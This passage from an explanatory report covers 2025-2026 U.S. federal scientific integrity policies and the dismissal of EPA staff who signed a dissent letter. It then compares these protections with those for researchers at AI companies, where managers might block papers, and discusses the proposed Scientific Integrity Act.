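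In September, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* that NSF had also removed its references to political interference.

### The dissent letters

In 2025, staff at several agencies criticised their leaders in open letters. EPA staff signed a "declaration of dissent" addressed to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin. On 3 July, EPA put 139 signers on paid leave while it investigated them. It extended the leave to 1 August (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Extends Leave for Staffers Who Criticized Leadership*, 2025) and then to 15 August (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Again Extends Leave for Employees Who Criticized Zeldin*, 2025). EPA said it would not tolerate career staff undermining the administration's agenda. At the end of August, it began dismissing some of the signers and suspended others without pay.

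The Federal Emergency Management Agency put about 30 employees on leave that month after they signed a letter warning that cuts had left the country less prepared for disasters. When hundreds of NIH staff signed a statement in June criticising cuts to research, the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, initially responded that respectful dissent was productive, and NIH did not suspend the signers as a group.

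The letters are indirect evidence about research independence, because they were about policy and management rather than blocked papers, and because an agency can set some limits on how employees criticise it. Even so, an EPA scientist who saw colleagues lose their jobs for signing a letter would have good reason to hesitate before accusing a political appointee of suppressing a study.

### How far the comparison with companies goes

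Federal scientists have several advantages over researchers at AI companies. An agency generally needs a reason to dismiss a career civil servant, who can appeal to an outside board, while most American companies can dismiss an employee without giving a reason. Inspectors general can investigate an agency's leaders and publish what they find, and journalists can request the agency's emails under freedom of information law. The public would probably know much less about the hurricane case if it had happened inside a private company.

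A rule against dismissing a scientist for an unwelcome finding does little good, however, if the agency can abolish the scientist's office. Goldman (2026), in *Attacks on Independent Science and How We're Fighting Back*, counts nearly 95,000 science employees who had left the government or lost their jobs since January 2025. Many may have left voluntarily, and budget cuts and reorganisations affected people who had never challenged anyone.

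If policies fail to restrain an agency's leaders even with these advantages, a policy that an AI company enforces alone is unlikely to do better. The comparison is inexact because a new president can replace the leaders of every agency at once and reverse a predecessor's rules, while a company's managers may stay for decades and want to keep their customers' trust. But commercial pressure may be more constant than political pressure, since a company has sales to protect on every product and few government studies attract a president's attention.

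The hurricane case also shows why an outside investigator needs authority over everyone involved. For example, an investigator with authority only over Google DeepMind could question the manager who blocked a paper, but not a Google executive who had ordered the manager to block it. An independent finding also would not deter that executive if the company alone decided the penalty.

Supporters of a stronger system want Congress to put the agencies' policies into law. The proposed Scientific Integrity Act would require agencies to adopt and enforce bans on suppressing research. An agency could then no longer delete the ban on its own authority, as the Commerce Department did in August. The bill's sponsors introduced it in the House in February 2025 and in the Senate in May 2026. Like the federal AI whistleblower bill, it will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January 2027. The Union of Concerned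 Scientists claimed that such a law could have prevented all the interference it described in its testimony, reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet's *House Science Subcommittees Issues Testimony From Union of Concerned Scientists*. That is too optimistic, because officials sometimes break laws as well as policies.
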